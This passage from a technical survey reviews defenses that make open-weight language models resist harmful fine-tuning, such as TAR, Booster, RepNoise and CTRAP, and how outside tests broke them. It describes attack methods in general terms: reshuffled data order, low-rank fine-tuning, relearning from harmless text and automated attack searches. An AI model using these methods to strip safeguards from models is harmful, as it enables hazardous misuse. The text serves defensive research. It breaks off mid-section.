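Some attacks may also have succeeded despite the low averages. If three of the 26 biology attacks had restored accuracy to the full 70.5% and the other 23 had left it at 30.6%, the average would still be 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less consistent against low-rank fine-tuning and some step sizes. The simulated attackers had all trained the full set of weights.

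When TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the attacked model was usually poor at general knowledge too. This makes the attack less useful, but it could also hurt an ordinary user whose data includes some of the restricted material. Fine-tuning on unrelated data still worked. Training the biology version on economics raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

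Tests by other researchers have been less favorable. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark with nine tampering attacks, found that current defenses of this general kind were largely unsuccessful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) criticizes TAR along with other defenses.

### The refusal version

TAR can also protect a model's refusals. In this version, the simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, and the outer loss is the DPO loss, which is lower when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Lowering this loss doesn't require keeping the attacker's own loss high. Training took 100 outer steps, followed by a short round of ordinary fine-tuning to restore conversational ability.

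The gain was much smaller for harmful requests than for hazardous knowledge. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests to the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, the TAR model was less safe than the original, with a success rate of 31.4% against 14.7%. Its conversation score was also lower, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1. A model trained to redirect its activations on harmful requests, without simulated attacks, had the lowest success rate before tampering (1.4%) and the highest after it (84.8%). Resistance to prompts therefore did not reliably indicate resistance to fine-tuning.

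By the end of training in the refusal version, the attacked copies in the simulation preferred refusals nearly every time, at every point along the run. The real attacks used a different set of harmful conversations, and the test measured the answers the model wrote, not which of two given answers it preferred. Either difference could explain why training that worked almost perfectly in the simulation gave so little protection against the real attacks.

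### Which parts of TAR do the work

The researchers removed or changed parts of the biology version to see what each contributed.

| Version | General knowledge | Hazardous accuracy before attack | Average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, with λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
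| Both, with λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The simulated attacks provided nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning. But without the initial safeguard, the model's knowledge score was higher before an attack than after one, so a user who downloaded the model and changed nothing would have a model that scored 47.3%. A developer therefore has to count "no attack" as one of the attacker's options.

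Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowered the average score after attack by 4.7 percentage points and the general knowledge score by 7.8. A weight of 1 seems better for most purposes, but the main results use 4.

Sondej and colleagues suggest that much of the damage to general ability is avoidable. Their method, MUDMAN, changes a weight only when the unlearning gradient and the gradient for retained text have the same sign, and this rule accounted for most of its 40% improvement over an adapted version of TAR. However, they removed TAR's initial safeguard to compare only the simulated-attack parts, and their largest model had 1 billion weights.

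### Longer simulated runs

Tamirisa and colleagues tried K = 8, 16, 32 and 64 and tested each model with a 1,000-step attack. As K increased, the attacker's loss stayed on a plateau for longer and at a higher level before it fell. A developer can therefore make a model more resistant by simulating more steps, but this adds computation to every outer step.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces this cost with a method called PATCHER. The developer runs a simulated attack of 300 steps, records the total change in the weights as a vector δ, and reuses δ for many updates. With L_safe for the loss on safe answers, the developer lowers

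$$\alpha L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where α is usually one half. This takes the first-order approximation literally, since it treats the attack as a fixed addition to the weights. PATCHER used 15 simulated attacks, each for 1,000 updates, so it needed only 4,500 simulated steps in total.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and gained less after that. Reusing each attack for too long also weakened protection. On one benchmark, harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning 8.8% of the time when the developer recomputed δ every 200 updates, 11.0% when it was every 500, and 18.2% when it was every 1,000.

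The paper supports longer simulations with a bound on the relative error σ in the outer gradient. Let T_train be the simulated number of steps, T_test the real attacker's number and η the learning rate. For small η, and as long as the simulation is no longer than the real attack,

$$\sigma \le \eta\big[M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G \,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the attacker's and the developer's losses, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the developer's. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, but the first term comes from the first-order approximation and remains even if the simulation is as long as the attack. The developer needs σ below 1 to be sure that a small step helps. If ηM₋ is 0.001, the first term alone is 2 for a 2,000-step attack like those in the paper's tests, so the bound gives a reason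 why longer simulations might help but does not guarantee it.

### Attacks missing from the simulation

An earlier version of TAR failed against one type of attack, which trained the model on harmless and hazardous text in separate stages. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions averaged 58.7% after these attacks, so they recovered about three quarters of the original model's advantage over guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a 64-step version of the attack to those simulated in training, and average accuracy fell to 29.7%. The tested attacks were about eight times as long as the simulated version and did not match it exactly.

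The change also helped against other attacks. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two were of the added type, so the average over the other 24 must have fallen from about 43.8% to about 35.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that developers can patch specific weaknesses, but the same result shows how much the protection depends on the threat set. In the earlier version, the simulated attackers trained only on hazardous text, and the defense failed against an attacker that added a stage of training on harmless text. The developer could fix this only after someone had found the attack, and can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

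The researchers chose many of their test attacks early on and added others when those attacks broke intermediate versions of TAR. Developing a defense with some of the final tests in view is sensible engineering, but it means the 35.2% average probably overstates how well TAR would do against an attack its developers had never seen.

PATCHER's results depend on the data in a similar way. The table gives the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark after fine-tuning on three harmful datasets. The simulated attacks used a separate part of the first dataset.

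| Attacker's data | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the simulation | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Second dataset | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Third dataset | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The attacker used the same model and the same kind of fine-tuning in all three rows. PATCHER removed about two thirds of the successful requests when the data came from the simulated source, about half with the second dataset, and only 6% with the third.

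## Shorter substitutes for the simulated fine-tuning run

Training against a 64-step simulated attack, like the one Tamirisa and colleagues used, takes about 80 gradient computations per update, compared with one in ordinary training. Most later defenses use a substitute for the attacker that requires less computation.

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defenses and sorted their training losses into four templates: a bounded perturbation, removal of harmful information, a simulated attack, and a coupling of harmful to useful behavior. All four start from an alignment loss, L_align = L_s + L_c. The safety loss L_s is low when the model refuses harmful prompts, and the capability loss L_c is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. The attacker tries to lower the harmful loss L_h, which measures how badly the model predicts harmful answers.

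An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and useful, so a defense can aim to spoil either property. *Anchoring* defenses try to keep L_h high during fine-tuning. *Self-destruction* defenses let L_h fall but try to make L_c rise with it, so that the attacker is left with a broken model. Despite their name, the "self-destructing models" of Henderson and colleagues are an anchoring defense, because they only block the harmful task.

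### Bounded perturbations

The cheapest substitute replaces the fine-tuning run with a small change δ to the model. The developer minimizes

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta),$$

where Δ is the threat set and δ may change either weights or activations.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, observed that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts a model's activations on its refusal examples, and that a larger share of harmful data causes a larger shift. Their defense is untargeted latent adversarial training on refusals, with a one-step search that perturbs every layer. If g_l is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the activations at layer l, and g is all these gradients together, the perturbation at that layer is

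$$\epsilon_l = \rho \, \frac{g_l}{\|g\|}.$$

As with FGSM, this is the exact worst case only if the loss is linear within the radius ρ. Vaccine needs no harmful answers and only doubles the training time.

Vaccine's protection is modest. In the original tests, users fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples. Vaccine reduced the share of harmful answers from 52.6% to 42.8% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and from 60.0% to 56.6% when 20% were. The Vaccine model gave harmful answers 42.4% of the time even when the users' data was clean, so it was poorly aligned to begin with.

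Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, perturb the weights instead. They solve

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where L_forget is low when the model has lost the hazardous knowledge. The inner search again takes one step along the gradient, which makes the worst-case forget loss approximately

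$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho \, \|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|.$$

The developer is therefore penalizing the slope of the forget loss at the released weights, an approach called sharpness-aware unlearning. The table gives Zephyr 7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions after someone retrains the model on forgotten material.

| Retraining | Ordinary unlearning | Sharpness-aware unlearning |
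|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |

Averaging over random weight changes, instead of searching for the worst one, gave 58% in the last row, so the search for a damaging direction mattered. The defense was still much weaker against more examples than against repeated passes over the same few. It reduced general knowledge only slightly, with MMLU accuracy of 42% compared with 44% for ordinary unlearning.

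The formula assumes that the attacker stays within distance ρ of the released weights and wants exactly the opposite of what the developer wants. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01. If each of 7 billion weights changes by one millionth, the model moves a Euclidean distance of about 0.08, eight times that radius. Most of the measured protection must therefore occur outside this radius, where the min-max problem gives no guarantee. Enlarging the radius did not work, because unlearning itself got worse at ρ = 0.1.

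A developer could instead restrict the search to the weights that matter most for safety. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in alignment loss. They designed their method for noisy training data and unfamiliar prompts, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model can change the other neurons too.

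### Removing harmful information

Another group of defenses tries to leave the attacker with nothing to recover. The developer minimizes

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta),$$

where the second term raises the harmful loss and R_purge penalizes useful structure in the activations on harmful text.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) pushes a model's activations on harmful examples toward random Gaussian noise at every layer. Its method, RepNoise, measures how far the activations still are from noise by comparing samples of the two. The argument for the method, from information theory, is that if a layer's activations contain no information about the input, no later layer can recover that information. Only raising the loss on harmful examples may leave the information in the model, unused.

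The results support including the noise term. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B Chat with six combinations of data size and learning rate, then scored its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. After the attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, while the model defended with RepNoise never scored above 0.13. When they removed the noise term from the defense, the model scored between 0.26 and 0.77.

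Later comparisons found much less protection. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 33.7% of the time after ordinary safety training and 32.1% after RepNoise. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that RepNoise slowed an attack at first but offered almost no protection after 400 steps. Tiansheng Huang worked on both papers, and each introduces a competing defense, so they are not independent replications.

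The information-theoretic argument assumes that the layers producing the noise stay fixed, but fine-tuning can change them. The harmful prompt enters the model with all its information intact, and an attacker can train the early layers to pass that information on again. Like MLAC, RepNoise needs examples of the harm in advance, and it may miss kinds of harm that those examples do not represent.

### One simulated step

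Look-ahead defenses keep the simulated attack but can make it very short. Their general form is

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta),$$

where R penalizes whatever the developer does not want to be true of the attacked copy θ′. MLAC and TAR fit this form with runs of many steps. Booster uses one step of fixed length α and minimizes

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|}\right)\right].$$

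The bracketed term is how much one harmful step lowers the harmful loss. Booster uses the first-order approximation, so each update computes three gradients, one of the alignment loss and two of the harmful loss, before and after the simulated step. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, safety training took 0.54 hours without a defense, 1.06 with Vaccine, 1.86 with Booster and 2.69 with RepNoise.

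When 10% of the users' dataset was harmful, Booster reduced Llama 2 7B's share of harmful answers from 33.7% to 8.3%, while Vaccine reduced it to 28.3%. Booster's advantage shrank when the dataset was two and a half times as large, with the same proportion of harmful data. The share of harmful answers was then 50.9% with Booster and 75.3% without a defense.

For a small step, the bracketed term is approximately α‖∇L_h(θ)‖, so Booster penalizes the slope of the loss at the released weights. Sharpness-aware unlearning does much the same, but it searches a ball around those weights instead of simulating an attack. Neither penalty controls what happens once the attacker has moved away from the released weights.

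Booster's penalty can be small even when further fine-tuning would lower the harmful loss much more. Suppose the harmful loss is 4 − w², where w is the model's only weight, and the developer releases the model with w = 0.01. A step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.012, so the penalty is small. But the slope gets steeper as w grows. An attacker who takes ordinary gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w by 1.2 each time. The loss falls by about 0.00004 on the first step and by a total of about 0.9 over 25 steps.

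The bracket can also be small because the model already predicts harmful answers well, so its harmful loss can't fall much further. Only L_align stops the developer from training such a model. This may explain why raising λ from 20 to 100 increased the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 5.2% to 77.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest more generally that a large λ interferes with learning to refuse. Increasing α, the length of the simulated step, from 0.1 to 0.5 also raised the share of harmful answers, from 8.3% to 72.4%.

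Booster's formula assumes that the attacker's data produces a gradient similar to the simulated one and that the first step is representative of the rest. A different kind of harmful data would violate the first assumption, and a long fine-tuning run would violate the second. When the attacker used the same kind of data as the simulation, the defense worked about as well with 50 harmful examples in the simulation as with 5,000, but it failed with 20.

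AntiDote replaces the gradient step with a learned attacker, which Zloczower and colleagues describe as a second network that reads the model's activations and produces a low-rank weight patch like those LoRA makes. The developer trains the model to keep preferring safe answers with the patch in place, and trains its general ability without the patch. A patch can represent the result of many fine-tuning steps without the developer having to run them. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote as a bounded-perturbation defense in their tables but discuss it with the look-ahead defenses, and it has features of both.

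AntiDote's threat set contains the patches the second network learned to produce. An attacker who trains all the weights can make changes that no low-rank patch can match, and even a low-rank attack may differ from anything the network generated during training. MLAC's learned attacker still runs gradient steps, so fine-tuning can reach the changes it makes.

### Making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

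The look-ahead formula can express either defensive aim, depending on R. Setting R(θ′) = −L_h(θ′) expresses anchoring, in which the developer wants the attacked copy to remain bad at harmful answers. Setting R(θ′) = −L_c(θ′) expresses self-destruction, in which the developer wants the copy to become bad at everything.

CTRAP takes the second approach. Yi and colleagues argue that a capable model can quickly relearn whatever a developer has selectively removed, so the defense should take away its general ability to learn. They simulate one harmful step and then train the attacked copy to answer ordinary conversations with a single repeated word, such as "error". With e for that word, the penalty is

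$$R(\theta') = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\theta'}(e \mid \text{context})\big].$$

Unlike −L_c, this loss cannot fall below zero, so the developer has no incentive to degrade the copy further once it has collapsed. The developer still trains the released model on the usual alignment loss, and it should behave normally.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on purely harmful datasets of different sizes. With 500 examples, the model gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time after ordinary safety training, 58–67% after Vaccine, RepNoise or Booster, and 11.3% after CTRAP. CTRAP's protection was already weakening, since its rate was only 2.5% with 300 examples. After harmless fine-tuning on film-review sentiment, news classification and mathematics problems, CTRAP's average accuracy was close to that of ordinary safety training. None of those tasks involves text that resembles harmful material, so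 the tests don't show whether legitimate work with sensitive material could trigger the collapse.

A low rate of harmful answers also doesn't show whether a model has collapsed or is refusing. Yi and colleagues show a sample answer that consists almost entirely of the word "error", which is clear evidence of collapse in that case. Their plot of the collapse loss is harder to interpret, because they describe the loss as rising during harmful fine-tuning, but by their formula it should fall as the model collapses.

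The fourth template leaves out the simulated attack and ties harmful learning directly to the loss of useful ability. The developer minimizes

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c),$$

where D_h is harmful data and D_c is ordinary data. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, use the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

$$L_{\text{couple}} = \cos\big(\nabla L_h(\theta), \nabla L_c(\theta)\big).$$

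SEAM makes the cosine between the gradients of the harmful loss L_h and the capability loss L_c negative, so a small gradient step that lowers L_h raises L_c. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. A gradient step of size 0.1 on L_h then lowers L_h by about 0.1 and raises L_c by about 0.05. SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, so the attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

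Differentiating the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, so Wang and colleagues estimate the derivative by comparing gradients at the current weights with gradients a short distance away, and they prove a bound on the error. The bound is loose when either gradient in the cosine is small, and the capability gradient may be small in a model that already does well on ordinary text. Unlike the template, SEAM omits the usual training loss on ordinary conversations, because Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved general ability better.

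Wang and colleagues report that SEAM models stayed low in harmfulness after weak attacks, and that strong attacks made the models' general performance collapse. The formula assumes that the attacker follows only the harmful gradient, and that the two gradients keep opposing each other as the weights change. Unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some steps lower both losses. In the example with a cosine of −0.5, a step of size 0.1 against the sum of the two gradients lowers each loss by about 0.05. An attacker who also trains on ordinary data could therefore avoid some of the damage.

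SDD creates the coupling through its training data. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the developer trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with fluent, high-quality answers to something else. An attacker then has to undo that association, which the defense assumes will damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. The assumption could easily fail, because a harmful answer that addresses its prompt is itself an example of following instructions. Fine-tuning on such answers might teach the model to answer harmful prompts again without damaging its other abilities.

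## What happens when the fine-tuner departs from the simulation

Every defense against fine-tuning makes an assumption about how the attacker will train. Once the model is released, the attacker can run the assumed attack several times, run it for longer, or choose a different one. Other researchers have tried all three, and most of the reported resistance disappeared.

### Running the same attack again

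Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR using the models each defense's developers had released. They only fine-tuned the models, as the developers had assumed an attacker would, and began by repeating the developers' own attacks.

The original tests of RepNoise involved no randomness. The attacker's training examples always came in the same order, and the model always wrote its most likely next word. With that order, Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most harmful of the five models scored almost the same as an undefended Llama 2 7B Chat after the same attack.

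TAR had the same weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues originally reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps failed completely against the biology version, and that a third raised accuracy on hazardous questions only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data. The best run of each attack exceeded 60%, compared with 70.5% for the original model. The published figures fell within the range of the reruns but understated what an attacker could achieve.

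An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time. A developer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing the defense hold, but an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Averaging over many runs gives the developer a more accurate estimate of the attack's mean performance, but it doesn't measure the best result an attacker can get from repeated attempts.

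The choice of attacks can distort an average too. TAR's first test used 28 attacks on the biology version, and 20 of them were variations of one kind of fine-tuning on one dataset. Low-rank fine-tuning largely broke the defense in both the original tests and the reruns, but only two of the 28 attacks used it, so this weakness barely affected the average.

### Why some attacks on TAR failed

Qi and colleagues also found that, in the failed runs, the first few steps of fine-tuning the TAR model produced extremely large gradients and a spike in the loss. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights enough to damage the model, which would explain why it did badly on the hazardous questions afterwards. When fine-tuning avoided the large early gradients, the loss fell smoothly and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy.

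TAR's resistance therefore came partly from making the start of fine-tuning unstable, which resembles gradient masking in image classifiers. This also fits TAR's training objective, whose outer loss rewards any starting weights from which the simulated fine-tuning runs fail. It rewards weights that make training diverge just as much as weights that contain no hazardous knowledge.

Another experiment suggests that the TAR model still had much of the hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the text its developers had used to preserve general ability, which was not supposed to contain anything hazardous, and its accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered. RepNoise models also went back to answering harmful requests after fine-tuning on a small set of harmless examples. Text without the hazardous information could not have taught it to the models, so the researchers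 conclude that developers should be careful about saying a model has "unlearned" something.

The economics test by Tamirisa and colleagues showed that not all harmless data has this effect. A company adapting the model to an unrelated subject might therefore leave the safeguard in place, but the developer can't rely on that for every harmless dataset.

### What TAR did to the model

Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used MMLU to measure how much TAR reduced the model's capabilities. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the biology version, before any attack. The last two rows of the table give the share of harmful requests the model answered, so lower is safer.

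| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

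The TAR model lost almost all its ability on GSM8K, while its MMLU score fell by less than 11 points. MMLU is multiple-choice, so it can be scored from the probabilities the model gives to four letters. GSM8K's mathematics problems require the model to write several coherent sentences, and it often wrote nonsense.

The TAR model also had trouble with harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used another language model, GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of its answers. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, and it is higher for garbled text. It averaged 3.8 for the original model and 16.4 for the TAR model.

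The last two rows of the table show that TAR made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general, perhaps because the extra training partly overwrote its earlier refusal training. Someone who downloaded this model and did not fine-tune it would have a model that knew less about hazardous biology but refused harmful requests less often.

### The developers' reply

In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accept the main finding and trace part of the problem to two of their own mistakes.

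One mistake was that the text meant to preserve general ability contained a significant amount of the material TAR was supposed to remove. Qi and colleagues had found that the first released model scored about 25% on the hazardous biology questions in the standard format, the score expected from guessing, but more than 45% when they changed the format and had people or GPT-4o read its written answers. The developers cleaned the data and trained a new model, which no longer had this weakness. But the new model was much worse at harmless biology, with a perplexity of 16.4 on the basic questions, compared with 5.0 for the first release.

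The other mistake was that a software library had replaced the researchers' random seeds with its own default, so the test attacks presented their data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during training. Once the researchers fixed this, they also found that results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run. At 500 steps, resistance was still consistent for nearly all their attacks, whatever the order of the data.

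The data mistake can't explain the successful reruns, because Qi and colleagues ran them on the new model. The seed mistake helps explain why the original results looked so good, since TAR seems to have adapted even to something as incidental as the order of the attacker's training examples.

The paper originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the revised version claims hundreds. The narrower claim is still useful. TAR simulates only 64 steps in training, so resistance at 500 means that the defense works against attacks much longer than the ones it simulates. The reruns of the original attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't contradict the revised claim. But the 500-step result is an average over attacks that the developers selected, and it applies to a model that can barely solve a school mathematics problem.

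### Training for longer

A developer can fix mistakes in data and seeds, but can't control how long an attacker trains. Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of training length while keeping everything else about the attack the same. They applied six defenses to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on a fixed set of harmful examples for three passes through the data (3,375 steps). They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and fine-tuned the undefended models in the same way.

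The six defenses were Vaccine, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and VAA. VAA perturbs the model's weights during training and emphasizes the refusal examples that the model currently handles worst.

The researchers saved 21 versions of the model during each run. They measured each version's harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for carrying out a harmful request. They measured general ability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

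In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Most of the defended models became more harmful during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as the undefended ones. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 without a defense.

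These four runs, all at the highest learning rate, show how differently the defenses failed:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | – | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 | 0.255 |
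| VAA on Zephyr 7B | – | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

With Vaccine, the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable than when the developer released it. CTRAP is supposed to make the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning, but the attacked model lost only about seven points of accuracy while becoming very harmful. VAA was designed to preserve refusals, but on Qwen3-8B it came closer to the collapse that a self-destructing defense aims for. Its final accuracy was 25.5%, about what guessing gives on four-option questions.

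VAA on Zephyr 7B was the one clear exception, with harmfulness never rising above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defense lowered the model's starting capability from 0.664 to 0.425. It also did much worse on Qwen3-8B, and nobody has shown which property of Zephyr made the difference.

"All 72 runs" sounds more decisive than it is, because a run counts even if harmfulness rose by only 0.022. A defense that ended at a score of 0.05 would still be useful. The average increase and the comparison with undefended models are better evidence. The experiment also has several limitations, most of which Zloczower and colleagues list themselves:

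- Each combination of model, defense and learning rate had only one run. The reruns of TAR and RepNoise showed how much a single run can mislead, although chance is unlikely to explain the same direction of change in all 72.
- The attack used one dataset and one training objective. The researchers varied the length of training and not the number of different examples.
- Three passes through the data is also a fixed budget, so VAA on Zephyr might fail in a longer run.
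- They used the 600 ability questions to choose the settings of some defenses as well as to evaluate them.
- They tested six of the fifteen defenses in their review, and none that tries to remove harmful information, as RepNoise does.

They also had to adapt sharpness-aware unlearning, a method designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, to prevent harmful answers instead. Its results here are therefore weak evidence of how well it works for its original purpose.

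Some of these limitations make the attack weaker than a real one. The attacker did not adapt to the defense or try to preserve the model's general ability. Simply continuing the attack was enough in most cases.

### Choosing among attacks

*TamperBench* gives the attacker more freedom. It tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, including harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmless data, and an attack on the model's internal representations. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result, as judged by StrongREJECT.

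The search's one restriction was that a result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without such a rule, a search can find models that comply with every request but have lost their useful knowledge. When the researchers removed the restriction, one attacked version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

The worst attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one that used TAR and one that used latent adversarial training. The developers of each defense had released the weights.

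TAR was the only one of the five that clearly lowered the worst case, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The researchers attribute 0.08 of that 0.27 drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

The two effects are hard to separate. The search required an attacked model to keep 90% of its pre-attack score, which for TAR means only about 0.16. An attacker could therefore satisfy the rule with a model that complied with harmful requests but knew very little. This makes the attacked TAR model less dangerous than its harmfulness score suggests, but only because the model the developer released to everybody was already poor.

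Another of the five is CRL, a defense that reorganizes the model's internal representations. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it, but CRL made no difference against malicious attacks.

Released models might not show a defense at its best, so the researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters, using the settings recommended in the original papers. The results were similar. Booster, SDD and two other defenses changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. A later version of Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, but the models were still very harmful after the attacks.

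Using a larger model doesn't seem to help either. In smaller searches, the same kind of harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, versus 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, versus 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Neither of the larger models had a special defense, so these results don't show how well the defenses would scale.

### Where Booster does work

Booster and several other defenses were designed to resist a weaker attacker, such as a customer of a fine-tuning service whose data includes a few harmful examples. *TamperBench* also tested this case, with an attack limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. It tuned each defense against the strongest version of this attack, then searched again for the strongest attack on the tuned model.

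Under these conditions, tuned Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and the reduction held up in a new search for attacks. The reduction was smaller on the base version of Llama-3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR reduced the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned and untuned version ended at 0.82 or higher.

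A defense like this may be worth using when a company fine-tunes models for its customers. The company decides how long the training lasts and can screen the data, so it can keep the real fine-tuning run close to the simulated one. The developer of a downloadable model can't do either, so the same defense may be nearly worthless in an open release.

People who download a model can also tamper with it without training it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that such tampering sharply increased harmful answers in models with safeguards against fine-tuning.

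### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defenses start with a model that has already learned something dangerous or can comply with harmful requests. A developer can instead remove hazardous documents from the data before training begins. This approach has no inner problem because the developer doesn't simulate an attacker, so a real attacker has no inner horizon to exceed and the developer has no hypergradient to approximate.

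In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They report that safeguards added after pretraining have resisted several hundred steps at most in tests by outside researchers.

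The comparison is not quite fair. Casper and colleagues point out that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, and that outsiders then find much less resistance. The figure for filtering comes from developers of the method, several of whom also wrote the review, and it needs the same kind of outside test before anyone can treat the gap as settled.

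There is still good reason to expect filtering to last longer. TAR and RepNoise both failed after fine-tuning on harmless data, which suggests that the attack reactivated something the model already had. If a model never learned a subject, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more data and training. In Henderson and colleagues' terms for task blocking, filtering is meant to remove the attacker's advantage over starting from random weights, at least for knowledge of that subject.

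Filtering has limits of its own:

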